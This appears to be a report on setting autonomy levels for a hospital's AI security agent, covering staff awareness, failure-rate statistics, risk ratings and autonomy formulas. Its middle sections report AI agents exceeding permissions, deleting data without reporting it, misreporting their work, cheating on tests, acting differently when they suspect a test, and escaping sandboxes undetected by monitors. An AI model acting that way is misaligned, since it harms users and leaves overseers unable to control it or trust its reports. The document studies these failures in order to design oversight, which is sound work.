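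The main critics are Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none of the three found that it changed with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels help designers much. They cite several airlines that drew up strict levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them, because pilots switch individual features on and off in many combinations. This is a fair objection to giving a whole system one level, but it is less of a problem if each task has its own.

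*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews' awareness rose as more of the procedure was automated, and they coped no worse with failures.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed while the automation kept working, and working automation may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also object that the awareness test asked crews which readings were important instead of what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference.

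Wickens and colleagues have a strong case on all of these points, but their use of the crews' own ratings is less convincing. Crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and the paper takes this as support for the lumberjack effect. But the crews' self-ratings and measured awareness went in opposite directions, much as they did for analyst B, and it is hard to know which to believe when the measure itself is in dispute.

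The critics have shown that results from students may not carry over to experts. They haven't shown that experts stay aware when their own automation goes wrong, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces. A hospital shouldn't assume either that its analysts will lose track of a more autonomous agent or that they will keep track of it. An experienced analyst whose display shows each step might follow the agent very well, while a new colleague on the night shift may be more like the students.

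### Agents that change their plans

The automation in these experiments mostly did a fixed job, but an agent built on a language model can choose its own steps and revise them as it goes. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes shared awareness less stable. The agent's plan may change halfway through a task, and its explanations can be fluent but rest on weak evidence. A software update or a new tool may also change its behaviour from one week to the next, so that what the analyst has learned about it no longer holds.

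Older theories of teamwork assume that people who keep talking and correcting each other will come to see the situation the same way. Lou and colleagues think working with an agent can have the opposite effect. If the agent wrongly reports that an infection began on ward 4, the analyst may ask what else on ward 4 is affected. The agent then bases its next steps on her question, and each reinforces the other's mistake.

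In "oversight decoupling", a person and an agent agree about the state of the work, but the person has lost control of how the agent makes decisions. For example, a hospital's security analyst and her agent might agree that malware is spreading, but an update has led the agent to put fast containment ahead of keeping systems running. Its reports still look sensible to her, so she discovers the change only when the pharmacy's systems go offline.

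Lou and colleagues mainly suggest checking whether the person and the agent expect the same things to happen next and give competing goals the same weight. The hospital could pause a simulation, have the analyst write down what she expects the agent to do in the next ten minutes, and compare her answer with the agent's logged plan. Lou and colleagues also want the agent to ask for permission again before it goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or hands work to another system.

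The paper is a commentary with no new data, so it provides no evidence of how often any of this happens. Human colleagues change their plans too, though Lou and colleagues argue that shared norms and accountability limit those changes. Still, retesting takes little effort, so the hospital should treat its awareness scores as out of date and test people again whenever the agent gets a new model, new instructions or new tools.

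### How much awareness each level requires

There is no established pass mark for awareness at each autonomy level, but a designer can work out what to test from what people have to do at that level. A human check should count as a safeguard only if the people on shift have shown, under a realistic workload, that they know enough to carry it out.

| Level | What the person has to know | What they should manage in a simulation |
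|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The state of the work and what the agent's advice is based on | Make a sound decision when the advice is wrong or missing |
| Human approval | What the action will do, whom it affects and why the agent wants it | Explain requests before approving them, and refuse planted wrong ones |
| Human veto | The same, and that a countdown is running | Stop planted wrong actions before time runs out, with other work open |
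| Execute and inform | What the agent has just done and how to undo it | Find and reverse planted wrong actions before they do serious harm |
| Fully automated | Which tasks the agent handles, where its limits are and how to turn it off | Notice from the overall results that it is failing, and shut it down |

At the highest autonomy level, nobody has to follow the agent's individual actions. The National Academies committee says that no one should expect people to step in before a system makes an error if it works too fast for them to monitor, although they may still be able to switch it off or change its settings. Safety then has to come from the agent's reliability and from giving it only tasks where a mistake does little harm.

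For the other levels, the pass mark should rise with the contextual risk. Missing one wrong isolation in five might be acceptable in the billing office but not on a ward. For the ward workstation, the hospital should test the nurses as well as the analysts.

If the analysts fail the test for an autonomy level, the hospital can improve the display or the training and test them again. It can also lower the agent's autonomy by one level, but analysts who can't follow the agent well enough to veto its actions may approve its requests blindly. If they fail the test for the lower level too, the hospital should let the agent do only what it would be allowed to do alone.

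## Measuring how often the agent fails and what a failure costs

When people can't catch an agent's mistakes, the damage depends on how often the agent makes them and how much harm each one does. The hospital can measure how often mistakes happen once it has decided what counts as one. It mostly has to estimate the harm by judgement, because experiments to measure it could hurt patients.

### Four kinds of failure

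The hospital's agent can raise a false alarm about a healthy machine or miss an infected one. It can correctly identify an infection but take the wrong action. It can also act without permission, which is a failure even if the result is useful. The hospital should count these failures separately because each rate has a different denominator.

| Failure | Example | Share of what | How to find it |
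|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Flags a healthy workstation | Machines the agent flagged | Examine every flagged machine |
| Miss | Leaves an infected workstation alone | Infected machines | Examine a random sample of unflagged machines |
| Wrong action | Disconnects the machine next door | Actions of that kind | Compare the log with what an analyst would have done |
| Action beyond permission | Changes a firewall rule | All runs, including successful ones | Compare the log with the agent's permissions |

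The agent's log doesn't record misses, so an agent that rarely flags anything can look excellent. The random sample corrects for this. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same method to check their search of two public databases for incidents involving AI agents. They read 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over and found 23 relevant ones. If the sample was typical, the search had missed about 230 relevant records in total.

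A successful result can hide actions the agent was not permitted to take. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 AI models on 23 hacking exercises. They passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, such as looking up the published solution. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. The agent would have received full marks on a test that measured only free space.

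It helps to grade these actions as well as count them. The online catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to conceal this. A hospital using the same scheme would treat an agent that read a single log outside its task very differently from one that changed a firewall rule and deleted the record of the change.

Any such count also depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It found three, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The UK government's AI Security Institute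 (AISI) uses software to detect cheating in its tests of AI models. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the software may miss cases.

Detection is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for attempts to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. With the weakest defences, 45 per cent of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting the monitor, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in a much smaller share of all its runs.

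### What 300 trials can show

An agent that handles 300 test cases without a failure could still have a true failure rate above zero. If it failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 cases in a row without a failure would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 per cent. If it failed half a per cent of the time, the chance would be 22 per cent. The test therefore makes failure rates above about 1 per cent implausible, but half a per cent remains plausible. Statisticians call 1 per cent the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. When a test has no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this bound.

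If the agent instead fails in six of the 300 cases, the measured rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 4.3 per cent. The agent would have only about one chance in 40 of failing six times or more if the true rate were 0.7 per cent, and the same chance of failing six times or fewer if it were 4.3 per cent. This range has a lower and an upper limit, whereas the bound for a clean record is only an upper limit. If the agent disconnects 40 machines a month, it may wrongly disconnect between 4 and 21 a year.

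The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are all of one kind. Suppose 280 were phishing emails, all of which the agent judged correctly, and 20 were decisions to disconnect a machine, six of which it got wrong. The overall failure rate of 2 per cent is then accurate for neither task, and the rate for disconnection decisions is 30 per cent, with a plausible range from 12 to 54 per cent.

It also assumes that the cases are independent. If the hospital replays ten old attacks 30 times each, it learns a lot about those attacks but little about others. AISI similarly gave Claude Mythos 5 one hacking exercise 43 times. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent of runs, with a plausible range of 10 to 36 per cent, but the estimate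 applies only to that exercise, in which the model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards.

Measuring rare failures takes far more trials. To show that the agent wrongly disconnects an intensive-care machine less than once in 1,000 times, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a wrong disconnection. At 40 disconnections a month, that would take more than six years, and the agent would have changed many times by then. A simulator can supply cases faster, but they are useful only if they resemble real ones. Otherwise the hospital has to make the failure less harmful, because it can't show that the failure is rare enough.

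### From the test to the ward

Even a large test can mislead if infections are more common in it than on the network where the agent will be used. Suppose the agent flags 90 per cent of infected machines and 5 per cent of healthy ones. In a test with 100 of each, it flags 90 infected machines and 5 healthy ones, so about 5 per cent of its flags are wrong. On the hospital's network, it checks 1,000 machines, of which only ten are infected. It flags nine of those and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones, so about 85 per cent of its flags are wrong. The agent is as good as before, but a smaller share of the machines it checks are infected. An analyst who relies on a vendor's test figure, even an accurate one, will therefore disconnect many healthy computers.

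Results also don't transfer from one model to another. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. Faisal reports that the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent. If a supplier replaced Neon with Hydrogen in a routine update, the hospital's old test results would no longer apply to its agent.

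These figures are averages over scenarios, so they can be low even if the agent fails often in one scenario. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, yet it would cheat every night in a hospital where that scenario came up nightly. Before relying on an average, a designer should check the results for the scenarios that resemble the job.

Another problem is that a model may identify the situation as a test. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so, and that this influenced a real choice, in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of tests. The figure was 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how treating the situation as a test changed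 what the model did.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. AISI staff reconstructed the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real.

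An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can raise or lower its measured failure rate, so the hospital can't correct the result by just adding a few percentage points. It can, however, make the test harder to distinguish from real work. Shadow mode uses live cases, which solves the problem of unrealistic ones, but the agent shouldn't be able to tell that its commands have no effect. The hospital should then compare the shadow results with those from the first months of real use. A large difference would suggest that one of the measurements is wrong.

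### What people believe about the failure rate

Once the hospital has measured how often the agent disconnects healthy machines, it can check whether staff judge the agent's reliability accurately. Suppose that in shadow mode the agent would have disconnected 100 ward machines, 30 of them healthy. Its true error rate is then plausibly between about 21 and 40 per cent. The hospital asks staff how many of the next 100 machines will be healthy. One analyst says 10, another says 25 and a nurse says 60. The hospital should show the first analyst the agent's mistakes and the nurse its successes. It has no reason to correct the second analyst, because 25 is within the plausible range.

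How much people misjudge the agent depends on which failures they have seen. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, average trust dropped by about one point out of seven after the robot's first failure. Failures on easy tasks seem especially damaging. In a 2006 experiment, Poornima Madhavan and colleagues found that people lost trust in an automated aid when it failed at something they could easily do themselves. But an easy failure is a poor guide to what software can do, because software may fail at an easy case and be excellent at hard ones, whereas a colleague who fails at easy tasks will probably fail at harder ones too. An analyst who sees the agent mistake a printer for a laptop may start ignoring what it says about malware.

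Trust is hard to restore after repeated failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) summarises an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three failures. It also describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators adjusted their trust to a robot's reliability within about 20 interactions if the feedback was clear.

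Twenty interactions are enough to learn that an agent fails three times in ten, but if it fails one time in 100, most people will see no failure in the first 20. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on before the car hit a lorry. The case shows how far reliance can grow while nothing goes wrong, although a single crash can't show how common this is.

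### A simulated team that trusts a bad robot

Kalluri's own work is a computer simulation of teams of five people and five robots. Each simulated person is a set of rules in a program, with a trust score from 0 to 100 that rises and falls as robots succeed, fail and send messages. Kalluri ran several scenarios 50 times each, and each run represented about 33 hours of work.

In one scenario, the robots were only 40 per cent reliable and the team succeeded at 33.4 per cent of its tasks, yet average trust was 73.2, the highest of any scenario. In another, the robots were 90 per cent reliable and the team succeeded at 63.8 per cent of its tasks, but average trust was only 38.2, the lowest. Kalluri concludes that trust and performance can diverge.

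This is true of real people too, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. Kalluri started trust at 70 in the scenario with bad robots and at 20 in the one with good robots. Trust then rose by 3 points with the bad robots and by 18 with the good ones. The final ranking therefore mostly reflects the starting points, and the simulated people correctly gained more trust in the good robots.

Trust rose even though two tasks in three failed, which is still odd because the program makes a failure count for more than a success. If trust responded only to results, the losses should have been much larger than the gains. They were about 55 per cent of the gains, so the simulated people must have gained trust from something else, probably the robots' status messages. The simulation can't show whether an incompetent agent that sends frequent messages would have the same effect on a night-shift analyst,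 but this is worth testing.

Kalluri also checked the model against a meta-analysis of experiments with real people. The simulated effect fell within the range found in people for four of eight influences on trust, including reliability and communication, but not for the other four, which included expertise and experience with robots. A hospital could use the simulation to think of situations to test, but shouldn't use it to predict its staff's trust.

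### What users remember and what they notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user hadn't expected. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. A language model helped find and sort the failures, and two researchers checked a sample of its work.

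In the largest category, with 15 per cent of cases, agents kept running without making progress. The next largest were ignoring an explicit instruction (13 per cent) and departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved (12 per cent). In 10 per cent of cases, the agent misreported what it had done. These figures are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the users had given their agents. Users are also more likely to post on Reddit about annoying failures than about dull ones.

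The researchers then surveyed 73 people who used agents often. They first asked each person to recall a failure, and only 36 described a specific one that fitted the definition. The answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Participants then read short scenarios, and each category was familiar to at least one person from experience. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a category was unrelated to how often they had experienced it.

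An analyst who can't recall the agent failing may therefore still have seen many failures. The hospital will learn more by asking about specific failures, such as "Has it ever told you that it had disconnected a machine when it hadn't?"

Each participant also rated how serious five categories of failure were and how easy they were to notice. Participants generally thought the more serious categories, such as agents bypassing security controls or taking major steps without asking, were harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they were giving opinions, not trying to detect failures. But if they are right, the failures that reach a hospital's complaint log will tend to be the less serious ones.

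People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 to 0.8 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the failure is easy to fix, or simply got used to it. The sample is also skewed, because the study recruited frequent users, and people who gave up on agents after a disaster were unlikely to take part.

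People who had experienced a failure first-hand more often proposed better instructions or more checking, while those who had only imagined it more often proposed limiting what the agent can do. Limits may be the better remedy, because an agent without the firewall password can't use it, whereas a rule in the agent's instructions only lowers the failure rate. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight of the 22 models still passed some exercises by cheating.

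### What people can know, see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents involving AI agents, and their main conclusion was that the harm from a failure depends on what the people nearby can do about it. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases for agents and read the original news reports, keeping cases in which the failure arose between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They grouped the incidents by what had broken down into 12 types of failure, after revising the groups more than 16 times. An incident could belong to several types.

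In the most common type of incident, which occurred 261 times, the agent went beyond what the user had asked for. In 224 incidents, people couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, and in 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected something else.

In these cases, people lacked information about the agent or control over what it did. Customers of the software company Cursor didn't *know* that "Sam" in support was an AI, and they believed its account of a company policy that didn't exist. A man who asked an agent to tidy a desktop couldn't *see* which files it was removing until 15 years of family photographs were gone. A researcher at Meta sent an agent commands from her phone but couldn't *stop* it from deleting her emails. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer. Another user couldn't *undo* the deletion of a whole drive, because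 the agent's command had bypassed the recycle bin.

A better model might have avoided some of these mistakes, but Wang and colleagues argue that how bad a mistake becomes depends on how much the company lets the agent do between human checks and whether it requires a check before the step that matters. Even a required check can fail. At Amazon, changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but a coding agent that had inherited an engineer's special access bypassed the rule and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

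The researchers also sorted incidents by autonomy. In 453, the user took part at every step, and in 242 the agent took the lead. All 12 types occurred in both groups. The clearest difference was in failures that people saw but had no time to stop. The agent took the lead in 54 of these 60 incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Wang and colleagues collected only failures, so their data can't show whether agents with less autonomy fail less often. They conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures rather than whether it fails, but the data can't support the second part of that conclusion. The incidents also come from ten years of press coverage, and the more autonomous agents are mostly the recent ones. The high-autonomy group includes both agents that had to ask for approval and agents that nobody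 supervised, which makes it impossible to compare the five levels. The incidents are most useful as a list of things to ask about before something similar happens on a ward.

### Rating the risk on two machines

A hospital can rate the contextual risk of an action by asking five questions about what would happen if the agent got it wrong: how severe is the worst realistic harm, how many people would it reach, could anyone reverse it, how soon would it begin, and would someone notice in time? AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the general point that potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of the setting, but answering the five questions separately shows the hospital what to change.

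Suppose the agent uses the same command to wrongly disconnect either a workstation in the billing office or a server in intensive care. The server sends readings and alarms from the bedside monitors to the screens at the nurses' station. The monitors keep working without it, but a nurse has to be near the bed to see or hear them. Both machines and the ratings are invented.

| Question | 1 means | 5 means | Office workstation | Intensive-care server |
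|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Inconvenience | Death | 1 | 5 |
| Spread | One person | The whole hospital | 1 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Back to normal in minutes | Permanent harm | 1 | 5 |
| Time to harm | Days | Minutes or less | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of notice | Certain, before any harm | Very unlikely before harm | 1 | 2 or 4 |

Both machines are easy to reconnect, but the reversibility rating also covers the consequences, and nobody can reverse an injury to a patient whose falling blood pressure went unnoticed.

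The server gets two ratings for the chance that someone notices a failure, because that chance depends on what the screens do. If they go blank, the nurses will notice almost at once and walk to the beds. If they freeze on the last readings, everything will look fine while a patient gets worse. Software that blanks the screens when data stops arriving would lower the rating from 4 to 2 without any change to the agent, which is a good reason to keep the five answers separate.

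Adding up the ratings would hide such differences. An action rated 3 on every question scores 15. An action that might permanently injure one patient could also score 15, with 5 for severity, 5 for reversibility, 1 for spread and 2 for each of the others. The ratings are also only ranks, so a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2. If the hospital needs a single figure to choose a level, it should estimate what the failures would cost on each machine.

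The hospital should also rate the opposite mistake, leaving an infected machine connected. If ransomware takes over the intensive-care server, the nurses' screens could be down for days. A high rating for wrongly disconnecting a machine is a reason to decide carefully, but it doesn't mean that leaving the machine connected is safer.

### When raters disagree

A nurse, an analyst and the engineer who maintains the monitors may give the server quite different ratings. They should rate it separately first, as in a Delphi survey. Similarly, two members of Wang's team independently sorted 139 of the incidents, compared their answers, and settled the differences by discussion and by going back to the source reports.

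They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the types of failure.

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most actions in a hospital network are harmless. Suppose two raters each mark 10 out of 100 actions as dangerous and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance alone they would agree on 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Despite their 90 per cent agreement rate, they agree on only five of the 15 actions that either of them considers dangerous.

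The next step depends on why people disagree. Often they differ about a fact, such as whether the screens freeze or go blank, and the engineer can disconnect a test server and look. Sometimes they read the question differently. The analyst may have rated how easily she can reconnect the server, while the nurse rated what happens to the patient. The hospital should then rewrite the question and ask everyone again. Or they may have different situations in mind, such as a full unit at night and a half-empty one at noon, and the action then needs two ratings.

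Some disagreements are about values. Two people may agree that a wrong disconnection would delay an operation by an hour but disagree about how bad that is. More data won't settle this, and averaging their answers would hide the disagreement. Whoever is responsible for patient safety should decide, and record the reasons along with the dissenting view.

Until the hospital settles a disagreement, it is sensible to use the higher rating, especially if it comes from someone close to the patient. A deadline for settling it helps, because always using the higher rating would let the most anxious rater decide everything, and delays in stopping an attack can hurt patients too. The hospital should also ask about the raters' experience, because people in the study by Mittal and colleagues rated failures they had lived through as less serious. If a veteran analyst gives a wrong disconnection a 2 and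 a newcomer gives it a 4, the hospital should ask the veteran what happened the last time. She may describe a quick recovery that the newcomer doesn't know about, or a patient who avoided harm only by luck.

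## Turning trust, failure rate and risk into an autonomy level

After the hospital has collected staff trust ratings, measured the agent's failure rate and rated the contextual risk, someone still has to choose an autonomy level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that this choice is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. For example, designers may require an agent to ask before isolating a machine, even if it can do so without help. Designers can choose the level by discussion, but a written rule is easier to check and challenge.

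### A formula for security teams

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose such a rule for AI in a SOC:

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, from 0 (a person does everything) to 1 (the AI acts alone). C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much complexity and risk count. The first bracket measures how demanding the task is, and the second measures how much trust is missing. Their product is the share of control that stays with people.

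Trust has its own formula, T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U), where E is how well the AI explains itself, P is its performance history, U is its uncertainty, and the weights α1, α2 and α3 add up to 1. Mohsin and colleagues describe trust as the analyst's confidence in the AI, but this score can be calculated without asking the analyst anything.

The score can also rise for the wrong reason. Suppose the three weights are equal, the agent is right seven times in ten (P = 0.7) and its uncertainty is 0.2. If its explanations improve from 0.3 to 0.9, trust rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the agent gets more autonomy while making as many mistakes as before. Better explanations mainly help a reviewer spot those mistakes, so they are a reason to keep the reviewer.

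The paper divides autonomy into five levels of its own, which roughly match the ones used here:

| Value of A | Level in the paper | Closest level on the five-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | 0, manual | None |
| 0.2–0.4 | 1, AI-assisted | Decision support |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2, semi-autonomous | Human approval |
| 0.7–0.8 | 3, conditionally autonomous | Execute and inform |
| 0.9–1.0 | 4, fully autonomous | Fully automated |

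Nothing in the table clearly matches human veto. There are also gaps between the bands, so some results don't correspond to any level.

Disconnecting a server in intensive care, for example, is moderately complex (C = 0.5) and very risky (R = 0.9). The paper gives no weights, so this example assumes 0.4 for complexity and 0.6 for risk, which makes the first bracket 0.2 + 0.54 = 0.74. If trust is 0.5, autonomy is 1 − 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63, in the gap between human approval and level 3. If trust is 0.9, autonomy is 0.93 and the agent may disconnect the server without asking anyone, even though the risk to patients is the same.

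Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. It helped a team defend against simulated attacks on a port's depth sensors, iron ore conveyor belt and driverless train. At first the analysts checked everything it flagged. As they came to trust it, they let it handle more of the routine work, though they sometimes had to reverse a mistaken block. The paper reports that false positives fell from 70 to 35 per cent and the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

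Those improvements are large and may show that such an assistant is useful. But the paper gives no values for complexity, risk, trust or the weights in any of the exercises, so the results don't test whether the formula picks good autonomy levels.

### Full trust cancels the risk

If trust is 1, the second bracket is zero and autonomy is 1, however high the risk. The problem isn't limited to that extreme. As long as the weights add up to 1, the first bracket can't exceed 1, so autonomy can never be lower than trust. An agent with a trust score of 0.9 gets full automation for every task in the hospital, including the most complex and dangerous ones. (The weights do have to add up to 1 or less. The paper allows each of them to be as high as 1, which can make autonomy negative.)

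The formula also fails when complexity and risk are low. If both are zero, autonomy is 1 even when trust is zero, so an agent that always gets a harmless task wrong may keep doing it unsupervised.

Adding complexity to risk causes another problem, because dangerous actions can be very simple. Disconnecting the server takes one command, so the hospital might rate its complexity at 0.1. If it also rates the risk at the maximum of 1, the first bracket comes to 0.64, lower than the 0.74 above, and the agent gets more autonomy even though the action is riskier.

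Mohsin and colleagues evidently want a limit on autonomy that their formula doesn't contain. In their example of level 2, the system waits for an analyst before it isolates critical servers, and they want people to keep control of decisions such as taking a service offline.

### Caps, worst scores and gates

The simplest repair is for the hospital to cap the autonomy level at human approval for any action with a risk above 0.8, whatever the formula gives. The server's level would then drop from 0.93 to 0.6. High trust could no longer raise the level above the cap, though low trust could still lower it.

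Another option is to use the worst score instead of an average. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on twelve dimensions, including how far harm could spread and whether anyone can reverse it. One high rating puts the agent in the top risk tier. An agent with eleven ratings of 1 and a single 3 is therefore high-risk, even though its average is only about 1.2.

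This is a good way to ensure that someone examines the agent closely, but a poor way to choose its autonomy level. One of the twelve dimensions is data sensitivity, and specially regulated data counts as high, so an agent that handles patients' records would be in the top tier whether it disconnects intensive-care servers or drafts letters. Autonomy is another dimension, so a designer would have to know the autonomy level before working out the tier. Liu and colleagues use the tiers to decide which safeguards an agent needs, which is a better use for them.

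*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, with any weights, an average can rank a system that completely fails a critical measure above one that does not. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but its argument applies to any average. Suppose the measure where failure matters most has a weight of 0.2. A system that scores 0 on that measure and 1 on all the others averages 0.8, while a system that scores 0.7 on every measure averages only 0.7.

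Its remedy is to set a maximum rate for each critical kind of error. The system may work unsupervised only if the upper end of the plausible range for each error rate is below that maximum. The average score is useful only for ranking systems that meet this requirement.

Caps and gates prevent trust from raising autonomy above the level the risk allows, but they don't establish that the lower level is safer. Capping autonomy at human approval protects patients only if the approver catches mistakes, and for a minor action the burden of approval may outweigh the harm from mistakes.

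### Comparing approval with acting alone

Elementary decision analysis covers both points. Let p be the agent's failure rate for one kind of action and L the loss from one wrong action. If the agent acts alone, the hospital can expect to lose p·L per action. If a person has to approve, she catches a share d of the wrong actions (the catch rate), and the expected loss from mistakes falls to p·L·(1 − d). But each review costs c in staff time, and waiting for it costs w on average, because a real infection may spread in the meantime. Approval is cheaper when

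p·L·d > c + w

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the burden that review adds. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) used similar reasoning to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. The paper on financial documents derives an equivalent rule that leaves out delay.

Here are invented figures, in pounds, for two machines:

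| | Office workstation | Intensive-care server |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss from a wrong disconnection (L) | 200 | 50,000 |
| Expected loss if the agent acts alone (p·L) | 4 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a review (c) | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of the delay (w) | 30 | 300 |
| Catch rate above which approval pays | None | About 0.32 |

For the workstation, a perfect reviewer would prevent £4 of harm per action and cost £45, so the agent should go ahead without asking. But if the agent were wrong three times in ten, the expected loss would be £60, and review would be worth the cost if the reviewer caught more than 75% of the mistakes. For the server, review costs £315 and could prevent up to £1,000 of harm, so it is worth the cost if the reviewer catches about a third of the mistakes.

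This is less precise than it looks. If the 2 per cent comes from six failures in 300 test cases, the plausible range is 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. The server's reviewer may then need a catch rate anywhere from 0.90, at the lowest failure rate, to 0.15, at the highest, so the hospital still can't be sure that a reviewer who catches half the mistakes is worth having.

The loss is even harder to estimate, but the hospital can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends reporting this threshold so that readers can compare it with their own stakes. With a catch rate of 0.6, requiring approval to disconnect the server is worthwhile if a wrong disconnection costs more than £26,250. The nurses and engineers only need to agree on whether the loss would be higher than that.

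The same quantities apply to the other levels. Under human veto, a five-minute countdown limits the delay, so w is smaller, but d is also smaller if the analyst is often busy when the countdown starts. Under execute and inform, there is no delay, and the analyst prevents harm only if she can undo a mistake before most of the damage is done. She probably can if the mistake affects an office workstation. In intensive care, a nurse may miss an alarm within minutes, which may be too soon for anyone to undo the mistake.

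A designer can also make the comparison case by case. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read emails and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this. It did nothing if the probability was low, went ahead if it was high, and asked if it was in between. The thresholds depended on how useful or annoying each outcome would be. For the server, with a catch rate of 0.6, the hospital's agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 1 per cent. This works only if the agent estimates that chance accurately.

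The simple comparison also ignores that mistakes can build on each other. If the agent wrongly labels a machine as infected, it may then suspect every computer that exchanged files with that machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread through unreviewed actions. In one of its examples, the harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, and the extra term changes the cheapest policy from reviewing nothing to reviewing about a fifth of the actions. The hospital could add a similar term for labels that the agent relies on later.

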